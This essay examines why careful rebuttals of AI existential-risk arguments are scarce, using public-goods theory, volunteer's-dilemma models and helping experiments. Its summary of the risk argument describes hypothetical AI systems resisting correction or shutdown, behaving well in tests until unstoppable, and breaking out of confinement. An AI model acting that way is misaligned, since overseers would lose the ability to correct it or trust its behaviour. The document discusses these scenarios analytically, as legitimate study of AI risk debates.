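# Why careful rebuttals of AI risk arguments are scarce: free-riding, weak credit or no answer

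## What a careful rebuttal is and why it may go unwritten

The AI risk argument is that AI systems far more capable than people would probably pursue goals that nobody intended, and could end humanity or permanently disempower it. Its best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, take it seriously, but many of their colleagues do not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academic researchers, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Only a tenth of the people invited replied, so the percentage is rough. In the same survey, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least some of those who considered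 the risks overstated still thought they deserved concern.

Although many people doubt the arguments for AI risk, those who have looked for a critical literature report finding little. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to a London conference of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good), Garfinkel (2018) offered some criticisms of his own and remarked that hardly any sceptical experts had written out their disagreements point by point. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2019) took up the remark that February in *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, posted on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. "We have no good critics," he wrote, adding that he knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing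 so. Critics within machine learning, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, seemed to him to find the arguments so obviously wrong that they did not think it worth their time to do more than say so.

Similar reports have followed. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen, who spent several months reading about the subject, records his surprise at finding no sceptical work as deep as the books that make the case for alarm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found plenty of criticism in newspapers, blogs and interviews but hardly any scholarly publications that develop it rigorously. The abstract of the journal version (2026) repeats the point.

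Several of these witnesses, who report a lack of careful critics, are themselves worried about AI risk. Krueger has since founded a nonprofit called Evitable and co-written a paper on how AI might gradually disempower humanity. Nielsen believes the risk is real, and Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. People who find an argument convincing are likely to set a high bar for a good reply to it, so these reports are weaker evidence than a neutral count would be. Some careful rebuttals do exist, though they are scarce. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a long reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the AI risk argument.

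### The argument that a rebuttal has to answer

Swoboda and colleagues lay out the reasoning in five steps. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) condenses it into three: very capable systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and so the future will probably be bad. The version below draws on both.

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves, and these systems will act in pursuit of goals.
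2. Nobody can specify exactly what people want, so the goals of these systems will differ from what their makers intended. The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, to protect its goal against change and to acquire resources, because these things help with nearly every task. The name for this claim is instrumental convergence.
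4. When people notice that a system is doing something they did not want, and try to correct it or switch it off, the system will therefore resist.
5. A system that plans and persuades far better than people do will win that contest, and people will lose control permanently or die.

A critic needs to show only that one premise is false, but has to choose it carefully because the argument comes in several versions. Swoboda and colleagues include an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. In this scenario, a system that can improve itself gets better at doing so and soon far exceeds human ability. Even if a critic showed this to be impossible, Grace's outline would be unaffected, because it starts by supposing that very capable systems exist and does not depend on how fast they arrived. Krueger makes the same point in his post, observing that an AI could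 improve slowly in confinement and break out only once it was superintelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a premise about timing. They argue that engineers must get a system's goals right while it is still weak, because a failure after it has become powerful enough to kill everyone leaves no second attempt. Barnett and colleagues focus much of their criticism on this premise. They expect a long period between harmless and unstoppable systems, in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and engineers can observe problems and fix them. If they are right, the "one try" premise is false. Someone who worries about AI for other reasons could accept their point and still be worried.

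### Careful rebuttals and their substitutes

From here on, "careful rebuttal" means a public text that states the argument as its defenders would, identifies the step that fails, gives reasons, and answers the obvious replies.

Premise 4 is a convenient example, because 35% of Field's respondents agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. That opinion already picks out a step to dispute. To turn it into a careful rebuttal, an author would first grant that a system need not hate anybody to resist shutdown, since it needs only a goal that shutdown would frustrate. The author would then identify the fault, perhaps the assumption that the training which gives a system its goals cannot also make it accept being switched off. Next, the author would give evidence, such as experiments in which trained systems let people stop them halfway through a task. Finally, the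 author would answer the reply that defenders of the argument will make, which is that a system planning to resist would behave well in tests until nobody could stop it.

Most public criticism is shorter than that. Three invented specimens, all aimed at the same argument, show what tends to be missing:

- A dismissal: "This is science fiction, and no serious engineer loses sleep over it."
- A joke: "If my laptop tries to take over the world, I'll wait for the battery to run down."
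- An attack on motives: "Naturally the people who sell AI want you to believe it is all-powerful."

The dismissal identifies no faulty step. The joke does point to one, but it doesn't address the obvious reply that a capable system would foresee the flat battery and prepare for it. The attack on motives may be accurate about the people in question, but the five premises would be just as true or false if somebody else had proposed them. Nielsen had such texts in mind when he complained that rebuttals often amount to "mere proof by ridicule".

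Some careful criticism does not rebut the AI risk argument, because it addresses a different question. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does today, such as misinformation and the erosion of privacy. Such talk could be a distraction even if all five premises of the risk argument were true.

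It is hard to state the argument as its defenders would. Barnett and colleagues complain that they could find "no standard argument to respond to", and that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables instead of the premises a critic would want. They replied anyway, and one reader, commenting on a copy of the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, regretted that they had not tried to strengthen the argument before refuting it.

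### Who pays and who gains

Economists call something a public good if everyone can use it once it exists, whether or not they helped produce it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published refutation fits this definition well, because anyone can read it and it is just as useful to later readers. A student who was about to change careers because of a bad argument can reconsider, and a foundation can move its grants. The argument's defenders also benefit if they are willing to learn where it is weak.

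*In praise of negativity*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2020), gives a reason to think such criticism is especially valuable. Farrell draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people are poor at finding flaws in their own reasoning and much better at finding them in other people's. If so, believers in an argument cannot easily supply the criticism themselves and have to get it from people who disagree. But Farrell also notes that public intellectuals contribute most by improving other people's ideas, while they get ahead by polishing their own reputations. In a comment below the essay, the philosopher Neil Levy said Farrell was too hopeful on one point. Levy wrote that the person criticised will usually not see the criticism's strength or take it as a favour, and that the benefit goes to the intellectual community at large.

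A critic must first spend time reading. Nielsen set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the risk, and needed months. Many potential critics would start with less knowledge than he had: 63% of Field's respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and among academics the figure was 70%. Krueger points out in a second post, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), that merely giving the argument a hearing takes a significant amount of a researcher's time, and that busy people have to screen out most unusual claims by rules of thumb.

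After the reading, a critic has to write the rebuttal and then answer replies, which have no natural end. The arguments also change. Krueger noted in 2019 that the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, relied more and more on newer considerations, including the possibility that training produces a system that contains its own optimising process. A critic who had mastered the older texts would have had to do more reading. Critics from outside the field also risk sounding ignorant in public, as Garfinkel observed.

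A rebuttal can save people more time than it takes to write and still not be worth writing for its author. Suppose it takes the author *c* hours and saves *b* hours for each of *n* people, including the author. Let *r* be the value, in hours, of any private reward, such as a fee or academic credit. The rebuttal is worth having when *nb* is greater than *c*, but an author who considers only personal advantage will write it only when *b* + *r* is greater than *c*. If the work takes 300 hours and saves each of 2,000 people one hour of confusion, it saves 2,000 hours in total. Only one of those hours is the author's, so the rebuttal goes unwritten unless *r* is more than 299 hours. Real authors do care about other people, and some enjoy an argument, which is one reason public goods of this kind get produced at all. The calculation also assumes that the argument is bad and that a refutation exists.

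### Free-riding, diffusion of responsibility and not caring

When many people could write the same rebuttal, two separate mechanisms may keep each of them from starting. The first is free-riding, which means leaving a task to others that you would do yourself if nobody else could. A free-rider recognizes the rebuttal's value but would rather somebody else did the work. The second is diffusion of responsibility, the weaker sense of duty that a person feels when others could also act. It requires no calculation, because someone who is one of a thousand qualified people simply feels less obliged to answer than someone who is the only one.

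An editor who tells a researcher "you are the right person for this" may restore a sense of duty that had weakened because many others could write the rebuttal. But the same request gives a free-rider no new reason to write, unless the editor also suggests that nobody else will.

Waiting for others is only one of five explanations for the scarcity of careful rebuttals, and more than one of them may be true:

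- Experts wait for one another, each of them willing to write if nobody else could.
- Doubters have little reason to write, because people who think a danger unreal have less drive to discuss it than people who think it real, a theme of the essay *Motivation gaps*.
- Academic careers do not reward rebuttals, so a scholar who writes one gives up time that would have earned more credit elsewhere.
- Critics have no answer, and keep to dismissals because they cannot find the step that fails.
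- The rebuttals already exist, in scattered places such as those that Grace's *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* collects, and the people who complain have overlooked them or do not think them good enough.

The first explanation is easy to confuse with the second, because a researcher who is waiting for someone else to write the rebuttal and one who does not care both publish nothing. But they would act differently if nobody else could write it. Suppose a hundred researchers have the same sound objection to premise 4, and ninety-nine of them become unable to write. If the remaining researcher was free-riding, he will now write the rebuttal, because he can no longer wait for someone else to do it. If he never cared whether people believed the argument, he will continue with his own research.

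Krueger's description of Ng and LeCun sounds more like not caring than free-riding. People who think an argument is too obviously wrong to deserve their time do not seem to be hoping that a colleague will deal with it. But this is Krueger's impression of their reasons, and we don't know what either would do if no one else were able to reply. Asking one named person to write, and assuring them that nobody else is working on it, might be enough to persuade a free-rider, whereas someone who does not care would need a fee or some other reward. We cannot tell how many experts belong to either group by counting those who stay silent. We would need to compare cases in which the task is the same but the number of other people able to do it differs.

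## The view that each expert waits for another to write

Psychologists and economists have made comparisons of this kind since the 1960s. They used staged emergencies, small sums of money and dull online jobs rather than rebuttals, but the people they studied faced a similar choice between doing something useful for a whole group and leaving it to somebody else.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) quotes his conclusion that large groups fall further short of the best amount of a collective good than small groups do, and often get none. A member who supplies the good pays the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the group's gain, and in a large group that fraction is usually less than the cost.

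This reasoning does not carry over directly to rebuttals. A rebuttal is a public good that sharing does not diminish, so the author's own gain need not shrink as the group grows. A bigger group also contains more people who could write one. Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic signal. One phone call would help every commuter, but each may assume that someone else will call. With more drivers there are more possible callers, but each has more reason to drive on. To find out which effect is stronger, we need a model of how drivers reason about one another.

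### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that models this problem. Suppose *N* experts could each write a rebuttal, and one rebuttal is enough. If anybody writes, every expert gains *b*. Each expert who writes gives up *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody writes, they all get nothing. The experts decide at the same time, without consulting one another.

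In this game, *b* covers everything an expert gains from the rebuttal's existence, including any satisfaction at seeing other people better informed, and it must exceed *c*. The self-interested author who would have to work 300 hours to save herself one hour is not in a volunteer's dilemma, because she would refuse even if nobody else could write the rebuttal. The game describes only experts who care enough about the result to write it themselves if nobody else could.

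Such an expert has no option that is best whatever the others do. If someone else is going to write, she should abstain, and if nobody else is, she should write. The group could settle into an arrangement in which one particular expert writes and the rest abstain, but without talking they have no way to choose that person. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike and abstains with the same probability, *q*. The derivation is short:

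1. An expert who writes gets b − c for certain.
2. An expert who abstains gets b unless the other N − 1 experts all abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). On average, then, abstaining is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)).
3. People leave a choice to chance only if both options are equally good. Setting b − c equal to b(1 − q^(N−1)) and simplifying gives q^(N−1) = c/b.
4. Each expert therefore abstains with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).
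5. Nobody writes if all N abstain, and the probability of that is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The results for a cheap rebuttal, which costs its author a tenth of what she gains, and for an expensive one, which costs nine tenths, are as follows:

| Cost divided by benefit | Number of experts | Chance that a given expert abstains | Chance that nobody writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 77% | 7.7% |
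| 0.1 | very large | almost 100% | just under 10% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 0.9 | very large | almost 100% | just under 90% |

The chance that nobody writes does rise as the group grows, as Olson thought. For the easier rebuttal, it is nearly eight times as high with ten experts as with two. But it always stays below c/b, because it equals *q* times c/b and *q* is less than one. In a huge field, each expert almost certainly abstains, but there are so many experts that an average of 2.3 still write the easier rebuttal. For the harder one, the average is about 0.1.

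If free-riding explains the scarcity of careful rebuttals, the months of work involved therefore matter much more than the number of experts. Two experts already leave the laborious rebuttal unwritten 81% of the time, and a million more would raise that only to 90%. An expert in this game abstains if the chance that somebody else will write is greater than 1 − c/b. When the rebuttal takes little work, she must be more than 90% sure that somebody else will write it before she abstains. When it takes a lot of work, an 11% chance is enough. So a field could produce no rebuttal even if every expert in it wants one and would write it if alone.

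The chance that every expert stays silent can exceed the limit of c/b if experts overestimate how likely their colleagues are to act. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) mentions a panel of experts as a possible case, since members who find it tiring to pay attention can rely on a more diligent colleague. In Guha's model, some people are pessimists who always assume that nobody else will act, so they always volunteer. The others estimate how common pessimists are and adjust their own effort. Suppose the cost is a tenth of the benefit and the others believe that a fifth of people are pessimists. In groups of six or more, the others then stop volunteering altogether. If only a tenth of people are in fact pessimists, nobody volunteers in a group of six 40% of the time, which is four times the usual limit. If chance decides who is in the group, ten people will include no pessimist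 about 35% of the time, although Guha's model treats the problem as solved at that size because a tenth of ten is one person.

Experts can also talk to each other, which weakens the free-riding explanation. Diekmann found a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only when the players could communicate freely. AI researchers meet at conferences and write papers together, so a few who wanted a rebuttal could agree on an author or divide the work. Each might leave the organising to another, but sending an email takes much less work than writing a rebuttal. An editor could also ask for offers and choose one author. More people volunteer under this arrangement because they don't risk duplicating someone else's work. According to Bergstrom and colleagues, though, a larger group is still more likely than a smaller one to produce no offers in the symmetric equilibrium.

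### Unequal costs and waiting

So far the model has assumed that writing a rebuttal takes every expert the same effort, but a philosopher who has taught *Superintelligence* for years could write one much faster than a roboticist who has never opened it. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, worked out what happens when acting is harder for some players than for others. In the equilibrium where everyone randomises, the people who can act most easily are, oddly, the most likely to abstain, because each player's chance of abstaining has to keep the *other* players undecided. If your partner can act easily, she stays undecided only if you nearly always act. In Diekmann's illustration, three people see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, and in this equilibrium each non-swimmer is more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

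Diekmann doubted that people behave like this. He preferred the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot talk will look for an obvious solution. Here, that solution is for the person with the lowest cost to act. Diekmann tested the two predictions by giving 328 students in Mannheim one decision each, with real money at stake, and analysed the answers of the 301 who understood the game. In some pairs, volunteering would cost one player 10 points and the other 50, for a benefit of 100. Among players with the low cost, 95% volunteered, against 19% of those with the high cost. The randomising equilibrium implied 50% and 90% respectively, so Schelling's idea was much closer to the results, at least for pairs.

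It worked less well in groups of five. When one player's cost was 40 points and the others' was 50, only 30% of the lower-cost players volunteered, about the same as the 28% when everyone's cost was 50. A gap of ten points may have been too small for anyone to feel singled out. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) applied the game with unequal costs to punishing people who break social norms. They found that groups with unequal costs overcame the diffusion of responsibility.

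If these findings carry over to rebuttals, free-riding should be weakest where everyone can name the obvious critic. The AI risk argument may have no such critic. Many of the people who know the argument best, and could therefore analyse it most easily, accept it. Most doubters would have to start by reading about it, and none stands out as the person to write the rebuttal.

Experts can also wait to see whether someone else writes, which the basic game does not allow. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) analysed such a waiting game in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*. Each person knows their own cost but not the others', and everyone loses something until the job is done. Each decides how long to hold out. The person with the lowest cost gives in first and does the job for everyone, so free-riding leads to delay rather than permanent silence.

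People wait longer for someone else to act when the delay does them less harm. A witness to an accident finds every second of delay distressing, but a researcher who thinks the AI risk argument is mistaken loses little if it stands for another year. But *Superintelligence* came out twelve years ago, and each year without an answer should make a waiting expert less confident that someone else is about to write one.

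A deadline can end the waiting. In an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, groups of three had two minutes in which any member could pay a small sum so that all three would benefit. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) reports in *Yes, I'll do it* that someone paid in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two thirds of those cases only in the last moments. Someone thinking of writing a rebuttal has no deadline. The publication of a much-discussed book perhaps comes closest to one. Barnett and colleagues, for example, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares within the year.

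### Does anybody help?

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes the best-known experiment on groups and helping. Subjects sat apart from one another and overheard what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% reported the emergency, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person could and 31% of those who thought four others could. The average response time was 52 seconds for subjects who thought they were alone and 166 seconds for those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané attributed these differences to diffusion of responsibility.

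The effect on individuals was large, but the victim's chance of getting help barely changed. If five witnesses each have a 31% chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. With two witnesses who each have a 62% chance, it is 86%, and with a single witness it is 85%. The figures for two and five witnesses have to be calculated because, as Kopányi-Peuker points out, each group contained only one real subject.

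Psychologists have since run many variations on this experiment, with different emergencies and different kinds of victim. Bergstrom and colleagues cite two reviews of that work. In almost all the studies, individuals were less likely to help when others could. But the chance that *somebody* would help rose with the number of witnesses in some studies and fell in others. That chance is what matters to readers of a bad argument, because one careful rebuttal would serve them however many experts had declined to write it.

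Experiments with money can use larger groups and leave out the panic of an emergency. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the volunteer's dilemma once. Every member of a group received €10 if at least one of them volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of 3, 20% in groups of 15, 23% in a group of 39 and 21% in a group of 103. In the equilibrium derived above, fewer than 1% of people in the largest group would have volunteered.

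All sixteen of the groups with 15 or more members found a volunteer. At equilibrium, nearly half of the groups of 15 would have failed when volunteering cost €5, and almost four fifths when it cost €8. The groups of three did worst, with 67% finding a volunteer at €5 and only 41% at €8. There were only two groups of 39 and two of about 100, so the evidence on the largest groups is limited, but other researchers have found the same pattern. Franzen (1995), whose questionnaire covered groups of 2 to 101, found that volunteering levelled off at around 30% in groups of more than seven. In Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), people played 20 rounds in groups of up to twelve. Individuals volunteered less in the larger groups, but those groups were more likely to get a volunteer.

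In experiments like these, large groups tend to produce too many volunteers. In Kopányi-Peuker's group of 103, about 22 people offered to pay €5 when one payment would have been enough. If experts behaved like this, we would expect many overlapping careful rebuttals. Free-riding can explain the scarcity only if writing a rebuttal differs from these games in some important way.

### People who would rather do it themselves

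Large groups succeed partly because some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues designed an experiment to count them. They recruited 180 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and put them in groups of two to eight. In each round, one member received nothing and the others received $10 each. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 in some sessions or $4 in others, and the member with nothing would then receive $9 or $6, respectively. Only the first person to offer had to pay.

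The volunteers had 30 seconds to offer to pay. They could offer immediately, during the countdown, at the last instant or not at all. Nobody could see what the others were doing, so the timing of an offer showed what the person wanted. Someone who wants to pay should offer immediately, while someone who is willing to pay but would prefer that another person did should wait until the end.

Bergstrom and colleagues describe a person's motives with four quantities. The value of having the deed done, by anyone, is *b*. The value of having volunteered, whether or not one ends up paying, is *v*. The "warm glow" of being the person who actually does the deed is *g*, and the cost is *c*. These give three types of people:

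- A **let-me-do-it type** has g ≥ c. The glow is worth at least as much as the cost, so this person prefers to do the task even when others would.
- A **last-resort type** has g < c but b + v + g > c. This person will do the task if nobody else does, and would rather that someone else did it.
- A **no-not-me type** has b + v + g ≤ c, and would leave the task undone even if nobody else could do it.

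Diekmann's game contains only last-resort types. They are the free-riders on whom the first explanation depends.

When helping cost $1 and the payer stayed anonymous, 22% of people acted as let-me-do-it types, 38% as last-resort types and 21% as no-not-me types. Most of the rest volunteered partway through the countdown, which fits none of the three types. When helping cost $4 and the payer still stayed anonymous, the share of let-me-do-it types fell to 15% and the share of no-not-me types rose to 40%. In other sessions, the experimenters promised to announce who had paid. This raised the share of let-me-do-it types from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4.

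Bergstrom and colleagues detected no effect of group size on the share of people who volunteered at the first instant, so a larger group is more likely to contain at least one of them. If 15% of people are these let-me-do-it types, the chance that a group of 30 has none is below 1%. Even if only one expert in a hundred were this willing to write a rebuttal, a field of 500 experts would almost always include at least one.

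Some of the subjects' answers did not fit the theory. After each round the experimenters asked volunteers whether they would want to be the one who paid if there was a tie. About a quarter of those who had volunteered immediately said they would prefer the other person to pay, and about half said so in the sessions with a $4 cost and public recognition. These people may have felt that they ought to offer at once. The share of people who want to do the job themselves could therefore be lower than 15 to 36%.

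Some evidence suggests that the types exist outside the laboratory. People on a bone marrow registry, who know that other suitable donors often exist, were 14 percentage points more likely than others to volunteer at the first instant. However, there were only 23 of them, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Blood donors were more likely than others to offer at the last moment. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that these donors give blood because they believe supplies would otherwise run short.

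The same authors think that let-me-do-it types wrote most of Wikipedia. Fewer than one in a thousand of its users actively edit it, and anyone who writes an article on a popular subject can be fairly sure that someone else would eventually have done so. Donating a kidney demands much more of a volunteer. In 2014 about 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and living donors provided about 5,400. A potential donor knows that a patient may well die without the kidney, so last-resort types have every reason to come forward. The shortage persists because most people are no-not-me types about giving up an organ.

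Writing a careful rebuttal takes more effort than writing a Wikipedia article but is a smaller sacrifice than donating a kidney. We do not know how many experts are let-me-do-it types, who would make that effort even if someone else were willing to. If there are very few, rebuttals will be scarce, but free-riding need not be the reason. As the effort required rises, last-resort types, who would write only if nobody else did, also become no-not-me types, who would stay silent even if they were the only expert in the world.

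### Teams of 3, 30 and 300

Both the emergencies and the games with money are unlike professional work. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) came closer with a field experiment on Clickworker, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers advertised an ordinary-looking task without mentioning an experiment. Each worker earned €0.90 for spending about 15 minutes rating 30 internet forum comments on criteria that included hate speech. The researchers then asked for a volunteer to rate another 30. If at least one member of a team agreed, everyone in it would receive another €0.90.

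The teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, with nearly 600 workers assigned to each size. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, and the small differences between team sizes were consistent with chance. A second experiment with 2,733 people found almost the same rates. Most workers had noticed the size of their team, since 93% could recall it afterwards.

Workers were less likely to volunteer when somebody else could do the job. Among those who received the bonus only if they did the extra ratings themselves, 68% agreed to do them, compared with about 53% of those who could leave the job to somebody else. This difference measures free-riding, and it is modest. Only 27% agreed without any bonus, so the workers did find the task a burden. Their decision to volunteer seems to have depended on whether there were others, but not on how many.

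Workers who thought a teammate was likely to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves. This also fits the theory poorly, since they should have been happy to leave the job to the teammate. A worker who put the chance of a teammate volunteering ten percentage points higher was about five points more likely to volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to help do not want to look selfish, even to themselves. But they did not vary these beliefs experimentally, so the link may have another cause, such as helpful people assuming that others are helpful too.

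On average, workers also underestimated the chance that a teammate would volunteer. In teams of 30 and 300, they put it at about 70%, when it was practically certain. Guha's silent groups instead overestimate the chance that someone else will act. If experts resemble these workers, few will stay silent out of too much confidence that a colleague will speak.

Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that team size had no effect because the ratings were useful as data for research on hate speech. They ran a further experiment with 338 people in teams of 3 or 30. They told some participants that nobody would use the extra ratings, so the bonus was the only reason to do them. In this group, 72% volunteered in the small teams and 55% in the large ones, a statistically significant drop. Among participants who were told that the ratings would be used for research, the rate fell from 73% to 64%, which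 was not significant.

This is weak evidence that a purpose makes people ignore the size of their group. Volunteering fell in both conditions, by 17 points in one and 9 in the other, and with 338 people spread over four groups, the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. The main result is much firmer, and if it holds for scholars, who presumably think that a rebuttal serves a purpose, then the size of the AI research community is a poor explanation for its silence. But rating comments for fifteen minutes is a much smaller commitment than months of reading and writing.

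### How well the game fits rebuttals

An expert can look for a careful rebuttal and see that none has been published, whereas a driver who passes a broken traffic signal can't tell whether anyone has phoned to report it. Krueger, Garfinkel and others have also said publicly that such rebuttals are lacking. An expert who would write one only if nobody else did, and who read any of them, would learn that waiting had not worked.

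Many doubters have probably never seen these complaints, which appeared mainly where people who worry about AI read and write. An expert who writes nothing because she does not know that anybody wants a rebuttal is not free-riding. There may also be few experts who could be waiting for each other, since most of those in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. If only a few are ready to write, each has less reason to rely on the rest.

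Diekmann's game also assumes that one volunteer is enough, but the AI risk argument has several versions. Suppose there are five, each needing its own rebuttal, and treat each as a separate volunteer's dilemma among a very large number of experts. If the effort of writing a rebuttal is a tenth of what its author gains, there is a 59% chance that all five versions get an answer and practically no chance that none do. If the effort is nine tenths of the gain, there is a 59% chance that all five go unanswered. Waiting for others would therefore leave a few gaps if rebuttals took little effort, and would leave almost the whole argument unanswered only if the effort were large relative to the gain.

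The five rebuttals might also be of little use until all of them exist, because defenders could retreat from each refuted version to one that nobody had answered. Nöldeke and Peña, in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study tasks that need more than one contributor. In the most cooperative of the symmetric equilibria, a larger group has a smaller share of volunteers and is less likely to succeed. The same is true when one volunteer is enough, so Olson's pessimism about large groups holds in both cases.

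People in larger groups are not always less likely to act when a task needs nearly everyone. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) analyzes tasks that fail if more than a fixed number of people shirk. A joint statement meant to show that a whole discipline rejects the AI risk argument would be a task of this kind, since it might still succeed with a few signatures missing but not with many. If the burden of signing is small enough, there is a stable outcome in which each person becomes *more* likely to cooperate as the group grows. But it is always stable for everybody to shirk too, and very large groups end up there unless almost all members cooperate from the start.

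In the experiments, one person's dollar is as good as another's. With rebuttals, the people most eager to write may not be the best qualified. A field of 500 experts might well contain several eager volunteers who each publish a quick dismissal in a newspaper, and none who takes the trouble to state the argument properly.

Such a dismissal could discourage a better critic from writing. Suppose an expert thinks that a careful rebuttal would be worth 10 units to her and take 4 units of effort. If there were no other rebuttal, she would write it. But if she believes that a newspaper article has already provided 7 of the 10 units, her own text would add only 3, which is less than the effort, so she doesn't write it. Stefano Barbieri and David Malueg (2014) analysed a related game, in which players choose how much effort to exert and the group benefits only from the greatest effort. Bergstrom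 and colleagues report that in the game's equilibrium, both individual effort and the benefit to the group tend to be lower when there are more players.

Swoboda and colleagues found an abundance of loose criticism. Free-riding on quality fits that finding better than the simple picture in which everyone waits for someone else to speak. But it requires the better critics to regard the existing articles as nearly good enough, and a person who can write a careful rebuttal is well placed to notice that a newspaper column isn't careful enough. A weak early reply might even encourage such a person to write, if experts are like the Clickworker volunteers, who did more when they expected others to do their share.

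## The view that people who doubt the argument have little reason to answer it

An expert in Diekmann's game wants the rebuttal to exist and would write it if nobody else could. Many people who reject the AI risk argument may not want a rebuttal that much. They think the danger is imaginary, so they see little harm in letting other people believe in it, and they have other work to do. The fullest statement of this view is *Motivation gaps*, which the pseudonymous blogger titotal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. Titotal has written many articles against the AI risk argument and wanted to explain why so much other criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy.

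### Dave and Emily

The essay begins with an imaginary man called Dave, who has never thought about whether God exists. Two polite missionaries visit him with brochures and well-prepared arguments. Dave wants to hear the other side too, so he waits for atheists to visit, but after months none has come. He finds a big atheist forum online, full of crude jokes and complaints about parents. He takes the few real arguments he finds there back to the missionaries, who have an answer to every one, and he concludes that God probably exists.

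Titotal is an atheist, but the essay takes no position on God and argues only that Dave has reasoned badly, whatever the truth is. People who believe that their neighbours may go to hell have a strong reason to knock on doors, print brochures and pay scholars to prepare replies. Atheists have no comparable reason, and most would rather spend their time on other things. This difference in effort would exist whether or not God did, so it gives Dave very little evidence about who is right.

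Emily, who has just left school, makes the same mistake about AI. An advertisement from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, leads her to an article on AI risk. She then finds full-time researchers, polished videos and a friendly local group. When she looks for the opposing case, the top search result calls the risk bunk without giving an argument and moves on to the harms AI does today, and a Reddit forum offers mostly mockery. The people who worry about AI have professional replies to the best objections she can find, so she goes into AI policy.

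According to titotal, Emily has found a motivation gap, a difference in drive between people who think a danger is real and people who don't. Anyone who believes that AI may well kill everybody has an obvious duty to warn others, but someone who believes it won't has no such duty. The doubter may perhaps feel some irritation, but will see climate change or global poverty as more urgent. The essay puts the funding of AI safety at half a billion dollars, with dozens of organisations and hundreds of full-time staff. By comparison, titotal knew of practically no organisation devoted to scepticism about AI risk, and of only a handful of people who earned much of their income from it. The contrast is a little unfair, because many of the safety staff do technical work and never argue for the premises.

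Even a doubter who is provoked into writing may not write a careful rebuttal. As titotal points out, people who disliked campaigners' proposal for a six-month pause in AI development needed to oppose only the policy. They could say that a pause was unenforceable or would help China, without addressing any of the five premises of the AI risk argument.

### Why this is not free-riding

If titotal is right, most doubters are what Bergstrom and colleagues call no-not-me types. Suppose a rebuttal takes 300 hours, and a researcher would spend at most 20 hours to see the argument properly refuted. She would not write the rebuttal even if she were the only person who could, so she is not free-riding.

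A fee worth more than 280 hours of her time would change her mind. So would anything that made the refutation matter far more to her, such as a proposed law that was inspired by the argument and would close her laboratory.

The explanation best fits people who put the risk close to zero. Emily's new friends would consider someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% a sceptic, but with eight billion people alive, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths. This person has more reason to help reduce the risk than to refute the argument for it.

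Doubters within effective altruism are another exception. They care where charitable money goes, and half a billion dollars would buy many malaria nets. If the motivation gap is real, an unusually large share of the careful critics should come from in or around that movement. There is some sign of this, since Garfinkel gave his talk at one of its conferences and titotal writes on its forum.

### What makes a critic write

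Some doubters do write criticism, and in *Motivation gaps* titotal goes through their possible motives. Nearly all of these motives make the criticism worse.

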